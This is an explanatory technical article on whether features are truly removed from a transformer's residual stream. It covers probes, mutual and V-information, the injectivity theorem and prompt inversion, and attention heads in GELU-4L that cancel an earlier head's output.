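# Testing whether information is truly removed from a transformer's residual stream

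## The residual stream and four meanings of "removed"

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and usually its place in the text. Each layer of the network then adds something to it in turn. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

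Interpretability researchers often ask whether the residual stream still carries some feature of the input at a given depth, such as a word's part of speech or whether the subject of a sentence is plural. When a feature seems to disappear, the model's own components may have cancelled it, or a researcher may have projected it out, either to stop the model relying on it or to see how the model behaves without it. Papers on both cases use words like "removed" and "lost". Those words cover at least four different situations, and a test that establishes one often doesn't show whether the others hold.

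### Why an additive stream has no delete operation

A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head takes a weighted mix of material from the vectors at that and other positions and writes the result into the position's own vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small nonlinear network that works on one position at a time. Both write by addition:

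next vector = current vector + attention output + MLP output

The MLP receives the vector after attention has added its output. When the rule is applied at every layer, the vector after any layer is the embedding plus every attention and MLP output up to that point, which is how *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream. The rule omits normalization, a rescaling that usually happens just before a component takes its input from the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also leaves normalization out of the sum, on the grounds that for a given input it mostly just reweights the contributions.

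This rule has no operation that sets a coordinate to zero or overwrites it. Elhage and colleagues point out that a layer's output stays in the stream unless a later component reads it and writes its negative. Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023) found components doing this in a four-layer transformer.

Suppose an early head writes the vector (0, 2) to mark a plural subject and (0, −2) to mark a singular one. To delete the mark, a later component has to add (0, −2) in the plural case and (0, 2) in the singular case, so it has to detect the mark and match its size. If it adds a vector of length only 1.8, a tenth of the mark remains. The remainder still has the right sign every time, so a classifier can recover the mark by multiplying it by ten. Cancellation therefore deletes the information only if it is exact, or if the remainder is too small to distinguish from everything else along the same direction.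 Even exact cancellation removes only one component's output, and the embedding or another head may carry the same feature in a different direction.

The residual stream is additive but not linear. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that adding a vector v at one layer does more than shift the later vectors by v. It also changes the input to every later MLP and attention head, and so changes their outputs, which are nonlinear functions of that input. Likewise, removing a feature at layer 10 changes what the later layers add to the stream.

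### Probes and the information they measure

Researchers usually check whether a feature is present with a probe, a classifier trained on the model's internal vectors to predict the feature. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, adds a constant and turns the result into a prediction. A nonlinear probe, usually a small MLP, has one or more hidden layers between the vector and the prediction. A feature is decodable by a class of probes if some probe in that class predicts it better than a constant guess, which gives the same probabilities for every vector.

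A nonlinear probe can recover a feature that a linear probe cannot detect at all. For example, if two coordinates are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the feature is whether their signs agree, a small MLP learns the feature easily. A linear probe trained to minimize log loss can do no better than assigning 50% probability to every input, because the average vector is (0, 0) whether or not the signs agree.

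Mutual information does away with the choice of probe. It is the number of bits by which knowing the vector X reduces uncertainty about the feature Z:

I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

H(Z), the entropy, is the uncertainty about the feature before seeing the vector. H(Z | X) is the uncertainty that remains after an ideal reader with unlimited computing power has seen it. The difference between the two is zero only if the vector and the feature are statistically independent.

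Nobody can compute this mutual information directly for a real model, because the true distributions are unknown. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that H(Z) minus a probe's expected log loss is a lower bound on it. The bound falls short by exactly the amount that the probe's predictions diverge from the true probabilities. A good probe therefore shows that at least that much information is present, but a bad probe gives a bound near zero, which doesn't rule out any larger amount.

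Their own experiments contain such a shortfall. In English, part of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and an MLP probe on the vectors of multilingual BERT, an early transformer from Google, left 0.23 bits unexplained. By that estimate, the vectors hold at least 3.38 bits of information about part of speech. In Basque, the same kind of probe left 0.36 bits unexplained on BERT's vectors but only 0.29 on fastText vectors, which are fixed for each word regardless of the sentence. BERT's vector for a word almost certainly determines which word it is, so it must carry at least as much information about part of speech as the fastText vector does. The best of fifty probes had therefore failed to extract some of the information in BERT's vectors. BERT failed to outperform fastText in six of the eleven languages tested.

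An ideal reader is also the wrong reader for many purposes. Pimentel and colleagues noted that if no two sentences yield the same BERT vectors, those vectors hold exactly as much information about syntax as the raw sentence, so mutual information reveals nothing about what the network has done with it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the reader into the definition. Choose a class V of predictors, for instance all the linear ones. Let Hᵥ(Z | X) be the lowest expected log loss that any member of V can reach when it sees the vector, and Hᵥ(Z) the lowest that any can reach without it. The V-information is the difference:

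Iᵥ(X → Z) = Hᵥ(Z) − Hᵥ(Z | X)

V-information equals mutual information if V contains every possible function. If V contains only linear functions with Gaussian errors of fixed size, V-information is the R² of linear regression, up to a scaling factor. As long as each class includes all the constant guesses, widening the class never lowers V-information, which is at most the mutual information. When V-information is zero, no predictor in the class beats a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing features from vectors, calls this condition guardedness.

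Xu and colleagues use encryption to illustrate the difference between mutual information and V-information. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, because a reader with unlimited computation could decrypt it. Its V-information about those plans is close to zero for a reader who cannot break the cipher.

### What later layers can regain

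Mutual information obeys the data-processing inequality, I(t(X); Z) ≤ I(X; Z) for any function t, so applying a function to X cannot add information about Z. With the weights fixed, each transformer layer's output is a function of the previous layer's output, so the inequality applies to the vectors at all positions taken together. No later layer can recover information about the prompt that these vectors have jointly lost by layer 10.

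V-information does not obey the data processing inequality. Decrypting a message increases V-information, and transformer layers do something similar. Suppose an MLP receives the vector for "Paris" and adds a direction that represents France. An ideal reader gains no information, because it could already infer the country from the city. But a linear probe for the country now succeeds, even if it failed one layer earlier. So a linear probe that fails at layer 10 may succeed at layer 11.

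The inequality for mutual information covers all positions together, while most probes look at only one. Attention moves information between positions, so a vector that has lost a feature can regain it from another token. In decoder-only transformers, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, formalize how attention alone carries differences across positions in these models, while MLPs and normalization act within one. Therefore, only attention can restore lost information at a given position. The MLP's step there is a function of a single vector, so the inequality applies to it.

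Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, measured what looks like such a recovery. They trained transformers with the same data and architecture on different objectives, then estimated how much information a token's vector held at each layer about the identity of the input token. In the model trained to fill in masked words, the estimate fell through the lower layers and rose again in the top two. They noted that the information in a whole layer could not rise again like this, and took the rise as a sign that the extra information came from other tokens. In the model trained to predict the next word, the estimate only fell, and they described the model as having "discarded" information.

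That word is stronger than the measurement supports. To get an estimate, Voita and colleagues sorted five million vectors into 10,000 clusters and computed the mutual information between the token and the cluster label. The label is a function of the vector, so by the same inequality it can't hold more information about the token than the vector does. Part of the fall and part of the recovery may have come from changes in how well the clusters matched token identity.

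### Four situations and how they relate

A claim that a feature is gone from the stream can mean any of the following.

- The feature is absent. Its mutual information with the vector is zero, and no reader of any kind can beat a constant guess.
- Linear probes cannot decode it. V-information is zero for the class of linear predictors, though a nonlinear reader may still succeed.
- A stated wider class cannot decode it, for example all MLPs with one hidden layer of a given width. The claim is only as strong as the class, so the class has to be part of the claim.
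- The feature is present but unused. Some probe decodes it, yet changing its representation, and nothing else, makes no difference to what the model later computes or outputs.

Each of these claims applies to a particular place (one position or all of them, after a particular layer) and a particular range of inputs. If the feature is absent, every class of probes fails, and if a wide class fails, so does any narrower class inside it. But the failure of one limited class does not by itself show that a wider class would fail or that the feature is absent.

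Whether a model uses a feature is a separate question from whether the feature is present or a probe can detect it. *LEACE* explains that a model can use a feature only if its hidden states have mutual information with that feature, so it cannot use an absent one. If a restricted class of probes fails to detect a feature, it follows that the model doesn't use it only if the class is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear probes are much less expressive than a stack of MLPs, so the model may still use a feature they miss.

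Three of the five examples in the table below come from Huang and Chang (2025), *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, who trained a small vision transformer to count up to ten objects in an image. The model cuts the image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and adds a "CLS" token whose final vector determines the answer. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to predict the count from single tokens. To test whether the model used a token's vector, they copied the vector from a run on one image into a run on another and checked whether the answer changed to match the first image's count. The other two examples are invented.

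| | Used | Unused |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable by a linear probe | The count, in the CLS token's vector at the final layers | The count, in the object patches' vectors at the final layers |
| Present, but a linear probe recovers little or nothing | The count, in the object patches' vectors at the middle layers | Whether the prompt has an even number of letters, when the question is about the capital of France |
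| Absent | Cannot occur | The fall of a coin that someone tosses after the model has run |

In the final layers, probes on object patches exceeded 90 percent accuracy, but replacing those vectors did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes recovered little about the overall count, but moving one object's vector from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. This second result is less clear than its place in the table suggests, because the swap replaces the whole vector, including anything unrelated to the count. Also, when the source image held three objects, moving the same object's vector into a one-object image raised the answer to 2, never to 3. The middle-layer vectors may carry information that contributes to the count rather than the count itself.

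Language models can also contain information that they don't use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports on trials in which a model chose the wrong candidate answer. In one setting, a linear probe on the final-layer residual stream still identified the right answer 73.9 percent of the time, 37 times chance.

"Unused" can be as hard to establish as "absent", though, since both rest on a failure to find something. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small models to match brackets. A probe's predictions of nesting depth correlated at 0.67 with the true values, and deleting the directions the probe relied on did not reduce the accuracy of the harder versions of the model. But a further test indicated that attention uses these directions to select which bracket to attend to. Barez and colleagues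 similarly warn that when amnesic probing erases a feature to see whether behavior changes, a redundant copy elsewhere may keep the behavior intact.

Claims of deletion often rest on much weaker evidence than this. A researcher trains a linear probe at each layer, sees its accuracy fall toward chance, and concludes that the model has removed the feature. Barez and colleagues list this inference among the inappropriate uses of probing. It can do practical harm when someone has deliberately erased a feature, such as an applicant's gender, because the next MLP may still be able to use the feature even when a linear probe performs at chance.

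A stronger probe is the obvious remedy, but researchers disagree about what its success would mean. Barez and colleagues warn that an expressive probe may compute the feature from loosely related signals, or fit noise. They recommend simple probes where possible, along with a control task that uses random labels to measure how much the probe can memorize. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between learning the task from the vector and finding the information in it, so they consider the strongest probe always the best one. They seem right about how to test whether information is gone, because if any probe beats a constant guess on fresh data, the information was there. A weak probe is useful for testing what the model's next component could pick up with little computation, but its failure shows only that a weak reader can't recover the information.

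## Whether a transformer can lose information about its prompt

If a transformer gave two different prompts the same vector, it would lose whatever distinguished them. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that this almost never happens in a decoder-only transformer, even though several of its operations give the same output for different inputs. Normalization, for instance, largely discards a vector's length. The theorem nearly rules out deletion in the strict sense, where the vector and the feature share no mutual information, but it does not establish how hard the surviving information is to read.

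### The theorem and its proof

Let s be a prompt of at most K tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and let r(s; θ) be the vector at its last token after the final layer of a model with weights θ. Suppose the weights start at random and gradient descent trains them for any finite number of steps. Then, with probability one, every pair of prompts satisfies:

if s ≠ s′, then r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

A function is injective if it maps different inputs to different outputs. Here the outputs are the model's vectors, so two prompts with different vectors may still both get the answer "yes". According to a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, thousands of people missed this and posted ChatGPT screenshots as supposed disproofs.

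The theorem can hold even when operations merge some inputs, because it covers only the vectors that prompts produce, and there are finitely many prompts. For example, squaring merges 3 and −3. But if a thousand real numbers are drawn at random from a bell curve, the chance that any two are exact opposites is zero, so their squares are all distinct.

The proof starts by showing that, for a fixed prompt s, r(s; θ) is a real-analytic function of the weights θ. A function is real-analytic if, near every point, a convergent power series reproduces it exactly. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so is any function made by adding, multiplying, dividing (by something nonzero) or composing real-analytic functions. This covers embeddings, attention and MLPs with smooth activation functions such as GELU. It also covers normalization, provided the formula includes the usual small constant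 that prevents division by zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues then take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their vectors:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

This function is also real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, like a curve in a plane. Finding one setting of the weights with h(θ) > 0 rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, switching off the layers gives such a setting, because the last vector is then just a token embedding plus a position embedding. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can make the last position attend almost entirely to the first mismatch and copy the token there. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the weights that cause a collision for any pair also form a set of measure zero. Randomly initialized weights therefore cause a collision with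 probability zero, as long as their distribution has a density, as Gaussian and uniform distributions do.

Gradient descent has zero probability of moving the weights into a collision in any finite number of steps. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. To reach a collision with positive probability, a step would have to flatten a region that has volume into a set that has none. The step's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. This determinant is real-analytic and not zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else the step is locally invertible and cannot flatten a region with volume. The weights therefore still have a density after the step, and the same argument applies to the next one, whichever training examples it uses.

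Training can still bring the vectors of two prompts very close together. The theorem guarantees only that the distance between them isn't zero.

### Assumptions and exceptions

The proof requires step sizes between 0 and 1, smooth components throughout and at least one attention head per layer. Even under these conditions, someone can set the weights by hand to cause a collision. If two vocabulary items have exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other changes nothing downstream. Two identical position embeddings can also cause a collision if the remaining weights suppress every other signal of position. Random initialization followed by ordinary training produces such weights with probability zero.

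Rounding to low precision and activation functions with a corner, such as ReLU, violate the smoothness assumption. The blog post concludes that models with these components "will not be injective", but the theorem doesn't cover such models, so it doesn't show whether they are injective. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025), von Strauss suggests that a similar argument would work for ReLU, but does not develop it.

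Von Strauss also restates the theorem for each layer separately. At a given layer, either no setting of the weights keeps all prompts distinct, or almost every setting does. The result extends to smooth optimizers such as Adam, but not to training that clips gradients or updates weights in low precision, as many real training runs do. A more basic limitation is that computers store each weight with a limited number of digits, so the possible settings form a finite grid, which has measure zero. A result that holds "with probability one" over continuous weights therefore implies nothing strict about settings on that grid, and whether real models behave like the idealized ones has to be tested empirically.

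### Searches for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two other text collections and a set of Python code. They compared the last-token vectors of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision. They found no collisions in any model or layer they tested.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
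|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The distances grow with depth, but so do the lengths of the vectors. When von Strauss divided the distances by the average vector length in Llama and Qwen models, the ratios stayed roughly level from layer to layer, so the growth doesn't mean that deeper layers separate prompts better.

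For a harder test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose vectors lay closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. They again found no collisions, in more than 343 billion pairs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B. Gemma's vocabulary allows about 34 billion pairs of single tokens, a tenth of the reported total. The search therefore seems to have compared only continuations of the same prompt, which differ just in their last token. These pairs should be relatively easy to tell apart, because the last token's embedding directly enters the vector that the test examines, while a difference many tokens back has to reach that vector through attention.

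The blog post calls the collision threshold somewhat arbitrary and the search a "sanity check", which seems fair. The tests would have revealed a model that often merged ordinary prompts, but they covered only a tiny fraction of possible prompts and did not target the pairs most likely to collide.

### Recovering a prompt from its vectors

If every prompt has its own vectors, someone with access to the model can in principle work backwards from the vectors to the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT (Sequential Inverse Prompt via ITerative updates). It requires the model's weights and the vectors at every position of the prompt, all from one known layer. It relies on the fact that the vector at position t depends only on the tokens up to t:

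1. Start at the first position, with no tokens recovered yet.
2. Append a candidate token to the tokens recovered so far, and run the model up to the chosen layer.
3. Compare the new vector at this position with the observed one. If they match within a small tolerance, keep the token. If not, try another.
4. Move to the next position and repeat until the end of the prompt.

Recovering a prompt of T tokens takes at most T × V trials, where V is the vocabulary size. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first, which sharply reduces the number of trials. Recovery still works with noisy vectors if the error in each observed vector is less than half the smallest distance between the vectors of any two candidates.

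On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's vectors, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also succeeded every time but took more than an hour. In versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, SIPIT recovered all 50 test prompts of 10 tokens, after trying less than 0.22 percent of the vocabulary per token on average.

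Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2 Small, with the same access to every position. Their method puts a continuous vector in place of the unknown token, adjusts it until the model's output matches the observed vector, and then looks for the nearest real tokens. It recovered 66.9 percent of 10-token prompts exactly, and 97.5 percent with twice as many optimization steps and five times as many candidates. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts on which they compared the methods, and was 27 to 47 times faster. Most of their method's errors were on tokens that begin with a space, especially common words such as "the" and "of", whose embeddings lie close to many others. Names and digits rarely caused errors.

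SIPIT's success is limited evidence about what a single vector retains, because at each step it already has all the earlier tokens and uses the vector to identify only one more. It never has to recover the third token of a prompt from the vector at the twentieth. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

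### What the theorem implies about deletion

If every prompt has a different last-token vector, the vector determines the prompt S, and the prompt determines any feature Z that is a function of it, such as whether the third word is plural. No uncertainty about the feature remains once the vector is known:

H(Z | X) = 0, so I(X; Z) = H(Z)

Some features, such as the age of the person who wrote the prompt, are only correlated with the prompt. The vector holds exactly as much information about them as the prompt does. The same reasoning applies at earlier positions, where the vector is the last-token vector of a shorter prompt and so determines the text up to that point.

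In exact arithmetic, the model's own computation can therefore almost never remove a feature of the prompt from the vector. This holds even if one component perfectly cancels another's output, because the rest of the vector would still differ between any two prompts. Pimentel and colleagues' hypothetical, in which no two sentences share a vector, is therefore the normal case for decoder-only models, and measuring mutual information cannot show what the network has done with the text.

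The theorem doesn't cover edits by researchers, but it seems reasonable to infer that a low-rank linear eraser would usually keep prompts distinct. Such an eraser projects a few directions out of a vector, so two prompts would end up with the same vector only if their original vectors differed only in those directions. Llama-3.1-8B's vectors have 4,096 coordinates. If an eraser removed a single direction, the vectors for "the dog barks" and "the dogs bark" would have to differ along exactly that line to become identical. This is unlikely for any pair in a finite set of prompts. If all the prompts stay distinct, the erased feature keeps its full mutual information with the vector. The work on injectivity doesn't include a proof of this inference, and an argument about random directions wouldn't settle it, because researchers choose the directions by looking at the model's vectors.

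### What a failed probe can still reveal

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is never the reason a probe or an inversion method fails. This fits some failures well. For example, Słowikowski and Majewski's method missed prompts that SIPIT recovered from the same kind of vectors, so the failure was due to the method.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found a similar contrast in a model's outputs. They extended the injectivity argument from vectors to output probabilities and showed that, under mild conditions, no other prompt explains a model's responses as well as the hidden system prompt that generated them. They then told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love a particular animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and tried to work out the instruction from 10,000 responses. In 20 runs each, seven standard search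 methods never produced a prompt that named the animal, while the paper's own method did so in 18 of 20 runs.

The conclusion does not hold in general, though. It doesn't apply to a vector at a position before the relevant word, to a vector that someone has edited, or to a feature that the prompt does not determine. It can also fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Even where it holds, a linear probe's failure still indicates that the feature has little V-information for linear readers, because vectors can be distinct without making the feature linearly readable. For example, a feature could survive only as a difference in the seventh decimal place of one coordinate, where an ordinary probe would not find it and later layers would probably not use it.

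Even when different prompts produce distinct vectors, it can be hard to recover the text from a single vector. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert one last-token vector into inputs for a second language model, which then tried to reconstruct the original text. On 16-token passages from Wikipedia, the word overlap between the output and the original (ROUGE-1, on a scale from 0 to 1) ranged from 0.45 to 0.64, depending on the models. Performance collapsed when they trained on vectors paired with unrelated texts, so the second model was not merely guessing plausible sentences. In one case, the second model changed a list of 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards into one of 14 films submitted to the 80th.

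Longer passages were harder to recover. With Llama-3.1-8B, word overlap fell from about 0.60 for 8 tokens to 0.36 for 64, while the general topic survived much better. The theorem implies that the exact wording is still in the vector and could be found by running every possible prompt through the model, but for 16 tokens and Llama's vocabulary there are around 10⁸² prompts. Zhao and colleagues' reader missed about half the words, even though it had 640,000 training examples and used a whole language model, which makes it far stronger than the probes researchers normally use.

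### Finite precision and long prompts

The theorem sets no minimum distance between two vectors, so vectors that differ in exact arithmetic can round to the same values in a computer. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) had already proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that the final vectors for some pairs of prompts get closer as the prompts get longer. One such pair is a long row of 1s and the same row with an extra 1 at the end. Attention computes a weighted average, which hardly changes when one more copy is added to a row of hundreds. If the influence of position fades with distance, the two final vectors become arbitrarily close as the row grows.

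They measured this in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. When the prompt asked how many ones a row contained, adding one more digit at about 50 tokens changed the vector by an amount close to the limit of machine precision. With varied digits, this happened only in longer prompts, and in a copying task, commas after every third digit kept the vectors well apart. These results are consistent with the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, which allows any distance above zero. They also show why billions of comparisons between ordinary texts are not enough, since a random sample will hardly ever contain pairs whose vectors are this close.

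Finite precision makes some collisions between prompts unavoidable. With 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each, one of Llama-3.1-8B's vectors has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or nearly 17 bits per token, so there are more possible prompts of 4,000 tokens than possible vectors. Llama 3.1 accepts prompts of about 128,000 tokens, so some of its long prompts must share a last-token vector, although nearly all the prompts in this count are random strings that nobody would type. The count doesn't apply to the vectors at all positions together, because the number of vectors grows with the length of the prompt. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) uses a similar argument to bound the number of outputs a model can produce. At precision ε, a prompt of m vectors with d coordinates each, all within a radius r, can lead to at most (1 +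 2r/ε)^(dm) different output sequences.

Von Strauss worked out how much rounding a given set of prompts can withstand. Let m now be the margin, the smallest distance between any two of their vectors. If every vector moves by less than m/2, no two can meet. Rounding to multiples of δ moves each coordinate by at most δ/2, and so moves a vector with d coordinates by at most √d · δ/2. Collisions are therefore impossible if

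δ < m / √d

For Llama-3.1-8B, √d is 64, so a rounding step smaller than 1/64 of the margin causes no collisions. A larger step may cause them.

In tests on texts drawn from a pool of 100,000, von Strauss found no collisions in the instruction-tuned version of this model, either at its normal 16-bit precision or after rounding the vectors to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding scheme was crude, with one step size per layer set by the largest coordinate, so a better scheme might merge fewer pairs. When only the weights are rounded, the model still computes finely graded vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions with 4-bit weights, and in all three models they compared, the smallest distance between final-layer vectors was larger than with unrounded weights.

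The effect of prompt length on ordinary text is less clear. Von Strauss found that margins stayed fairly stable relative to the vectors' norms between 16 and 512 tokens. But the distance between two vectors, divided by the number of positions at which their prompts differ, shrank among the pairs with the lowest ratios. Von Strauss takes this to mean that long prompts are closer to practical non-invertibility. However, the ratio would fall even if the vectors stayed just as far apart, because two unrelated texts differ at almost every position and so the divisor grows with prompt length.

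Near-collisions also occur in short, ordinary sentences. *TIDE* (2026) compares the vectors that a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model produces for pairs of sentences differing in a single token. For the kinds of token it examined, the distance between the two vectors stayed small until the last few layers, and for numbers it was still small at the end. The paper also derives a bound implying that no MLP, however wide, can separate two nearly identical vectors without becoming unstable on other inputs. The model may therefore be unable to act on a difference that an ideal decoder could still detect.

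## Attention heads that cancel earlier outputs

The best-documented case of a transformer cancelling its own output comes from GELU-4L, a four-layer language model that Neel Nanda trained for interpretability work. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) showed that six attention heads together remove about nine tenths of what one earlier head writes to the residual stream. The experiments don't establish whether any information is lost along with that output.

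### Writing, reading and cancelling

Janiak and colleagues define erasure as three steps within a single run of the model:

1. A component adds its output to the residual stream.
2. Later components read that output and use it.
3. An erasing component reads it as well and writes its negative.

Elhage and colleagues had speculated that some components do this to free up limited space in the stream.

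To measure erasure, Janiak and colleagues use the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = a · b / ‖b‖²

b is the output of the writing component. If a is the residual stream at some later point, the ratio gives the proportion of b that the stream contains. If a is another component's output, the size of a negative ratio gives the proportion of b that this component cancels.

The plural mark from the first section is b = (0, 2). A stream vector of (5, 2) has a ratio of 4/4 = 1, so the mark is present at full size. If a head then writes (1, −1.8), which has a ratio of −3.6/4 = −0.9, the stream becomes (6, 0.2), with a ratio of 0.1.

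### Head L0H2 and the six heads that cancel it

GELU-4L has a 512-dimensional residual stream and eight attention heads per layer. Layer and head numbers start at zero, so L0H2 is the third head in the first layer, and "layer 2" is the third layer.

Janiak and colleagues ran the model on 300 random samples of its training data and tracked how much of each component's output stayed in the stream. For L0H2, the median ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output, stayed there until the end of layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention part of layer 2.

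Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output. Together they removed a median of 90.7 percent of it, with quartiles of 70.0 and 112.8 percent. In at least a quarter of cases, the six heads more than cancelled the output, and on their own would have left a small component in the opposite direction.

A negative ratio doesn't prove that these heads respond to L0H2, because they might write in that direction whatever L0H2 does. To test this, Janiak and colleagues blocked the direct path by subtracting L0H2's output from the value input of the erasing heads, leaving everything else unchanged. The value input determines what a head copies, but not which positions it attends to. With the path blocked, the stream's ratio after layer 2's attention stayed at 0.91, against 0.12 in the normal run. Janiak and colleagues estimate that around 85 percent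 of the erasure in layer 2 depends on this path. The ratio still fell somewhat after layer 2, so later components probably take part too.

This is good evidence for the first and third steps of the definition. The second step has less support, because the experiments don't identify any component that uses L0H2's output before layer 2 cancels it.

### How cancellation misleads direct logit attribution

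A language model gives every token a score for coming next, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. The unembedding matrix stores a direction for each token. A token's logit is the dot product of its direction with the final, normalized vector of the residual stream. That vector is a sum of component outputs, so researchers can split any logit into one term per component. Direct logit attribution (DLA) treats each term as that component's direct effect on the prediction.

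The split is arithmetically correct, but it is misleading when one component's term exists only to cancel another's. Suppose a head's output adds 1.0 to the logit for "bottom", and later heads respond to that output by subtracting 0.9. DLA attributes 1.0 to the first head, although removing that head would lower the logit by only 0.1, because the later heads would have nothing to cancel.

Janiak and colleagues looked for this pattern in 30 samples of training data. At every position, they took the model's two most likely next tokens and used DLA to measure how much L0H2 contributed to the difference between their logits. They did the same for the erasing heads, counting only the part of their output that depended on L0H2 through the value path. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.702. The fitted line had a slope of −0.613, so on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61 percent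 of L0H2's apparent contribution.

Janiak and colleagues also built prompts designed to make DLA misleading, choosing tokens whose directions line up with L0H2's output. On one prompt, "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly gives "bottom" a logit 1.07 higher than "top", and DLA gives L0H2 substantial credit for this. But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text of the same length, 300 times, the credit hardly changed, so L0H2 can't have been deriving the answer from the prompt. The same replacement drastically changed the scores of the four other heads with the highest DLA scores on the prompt.

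The replacement test would give the same result for a head that always favors "bottom" and whose output reaches the end of the model intact. Such a head would have a real effect on the logits, but that effect would not depend on the prompt. The projection ratios rule this out for L0H2, since most of its output is gone after layer 2. Janiak and colleagues recommend using DLA on varied prompts with different correct answers and checking it with activation patching, in which researchers replace a component's activations and rerun the rest of the model.

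*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same problem in Chinchilla 7B, a much larger model from DeepMind. Some of its MLPs partly undo the outputs of earlier layers, so the direct effect of those outputs on the logits is hard to interpret.

### What the projection ratio leaves open

Janiak and colleagues did not train a probe, so their results don't show that any feature became harder to decode after layer 2. Features could have remained just as easy to decode for several reasons.

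Other components may have copied the content before the erasing heads acted. L0H2's output was in the stream at full size throughout layer 1, where any head or MLP could read it and write the same content in another direction. The erasing heads could also do this themselves. If a head adds (2, −2) to the plural mark (0, 2), the result is (2, 0). The projection ratio is zero, but the mark is as large as before and a linear probe can read it from the first coordinate. L0H2 is also in the first layer, so its only inputs are the token and position embeddings, and later components may be able to recompute the same content from them.

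There may also have been little information to delete. Cancelling a vector that is the same for every input removes no information, however large the vector is. The cupboard test suggests that at least part of L0H2's output barely depends on the words in the prompt, though it could still depend on position, because the replacement texts had the same length. The cancellation also suggests that the output varies little between positions, unless the six erasing heads attend mostly to their own position. Attention mixes material across positions, so heads that attend more widely could hardly cancel L0H2's output at their own position if it differed much from one position to the next.

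Finally, the remnant itself may be readable. Suppose a feature has the value +1 or −1 along some direction, with equal probability, and cancellation shrinks it to +0.12 or −0.12. The stream's other content adds noise along the same direction, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best a probe can do with this direction alone is to guess from the sign, and it is right with probability

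accuracy = Φ(s / σ)

where s is the size of the feature and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

With σ = 0.25, the probe's accuracy is Φ(4), or 99.997 percent, before the cancellation and Φ(0.48), or about 68 percent, afterwards. With σ = 0.02, its accuracy after the cancellation is Φ(6), so it makes about one error in a billion. The projection of the feature onto its original direction is 0.12 in both cases, so the ratio alone can't distinguish a feature that is nearly unreadable from one that a linear probe reads almost perfectly.

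Even the 68 percent may be too pessimistic for a probe that sees the whole vector. The "noise" is other content, and if another coordinate also carries that content, a linear probe can subtract it and recover the feature. But the example is too optimistic in assuming that cancellation always leaves the same fraction. L0H2's remnant varied in size and probably changed sign in some cases. A remnant whose sign flips is much harder for a linear probe to use, although a nonlinear probe might still succeed if the rest of the vector indicates when the sign flips.

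### Cancellation in larger models

The evidence from larger models is thin. By late 2026, several groups had found later components whose outputs oppose those of earlier ones, but none had matched the L0H2 result, where researchers could identify both the writing head and the heads that remove most of its output, and cut the path between them.

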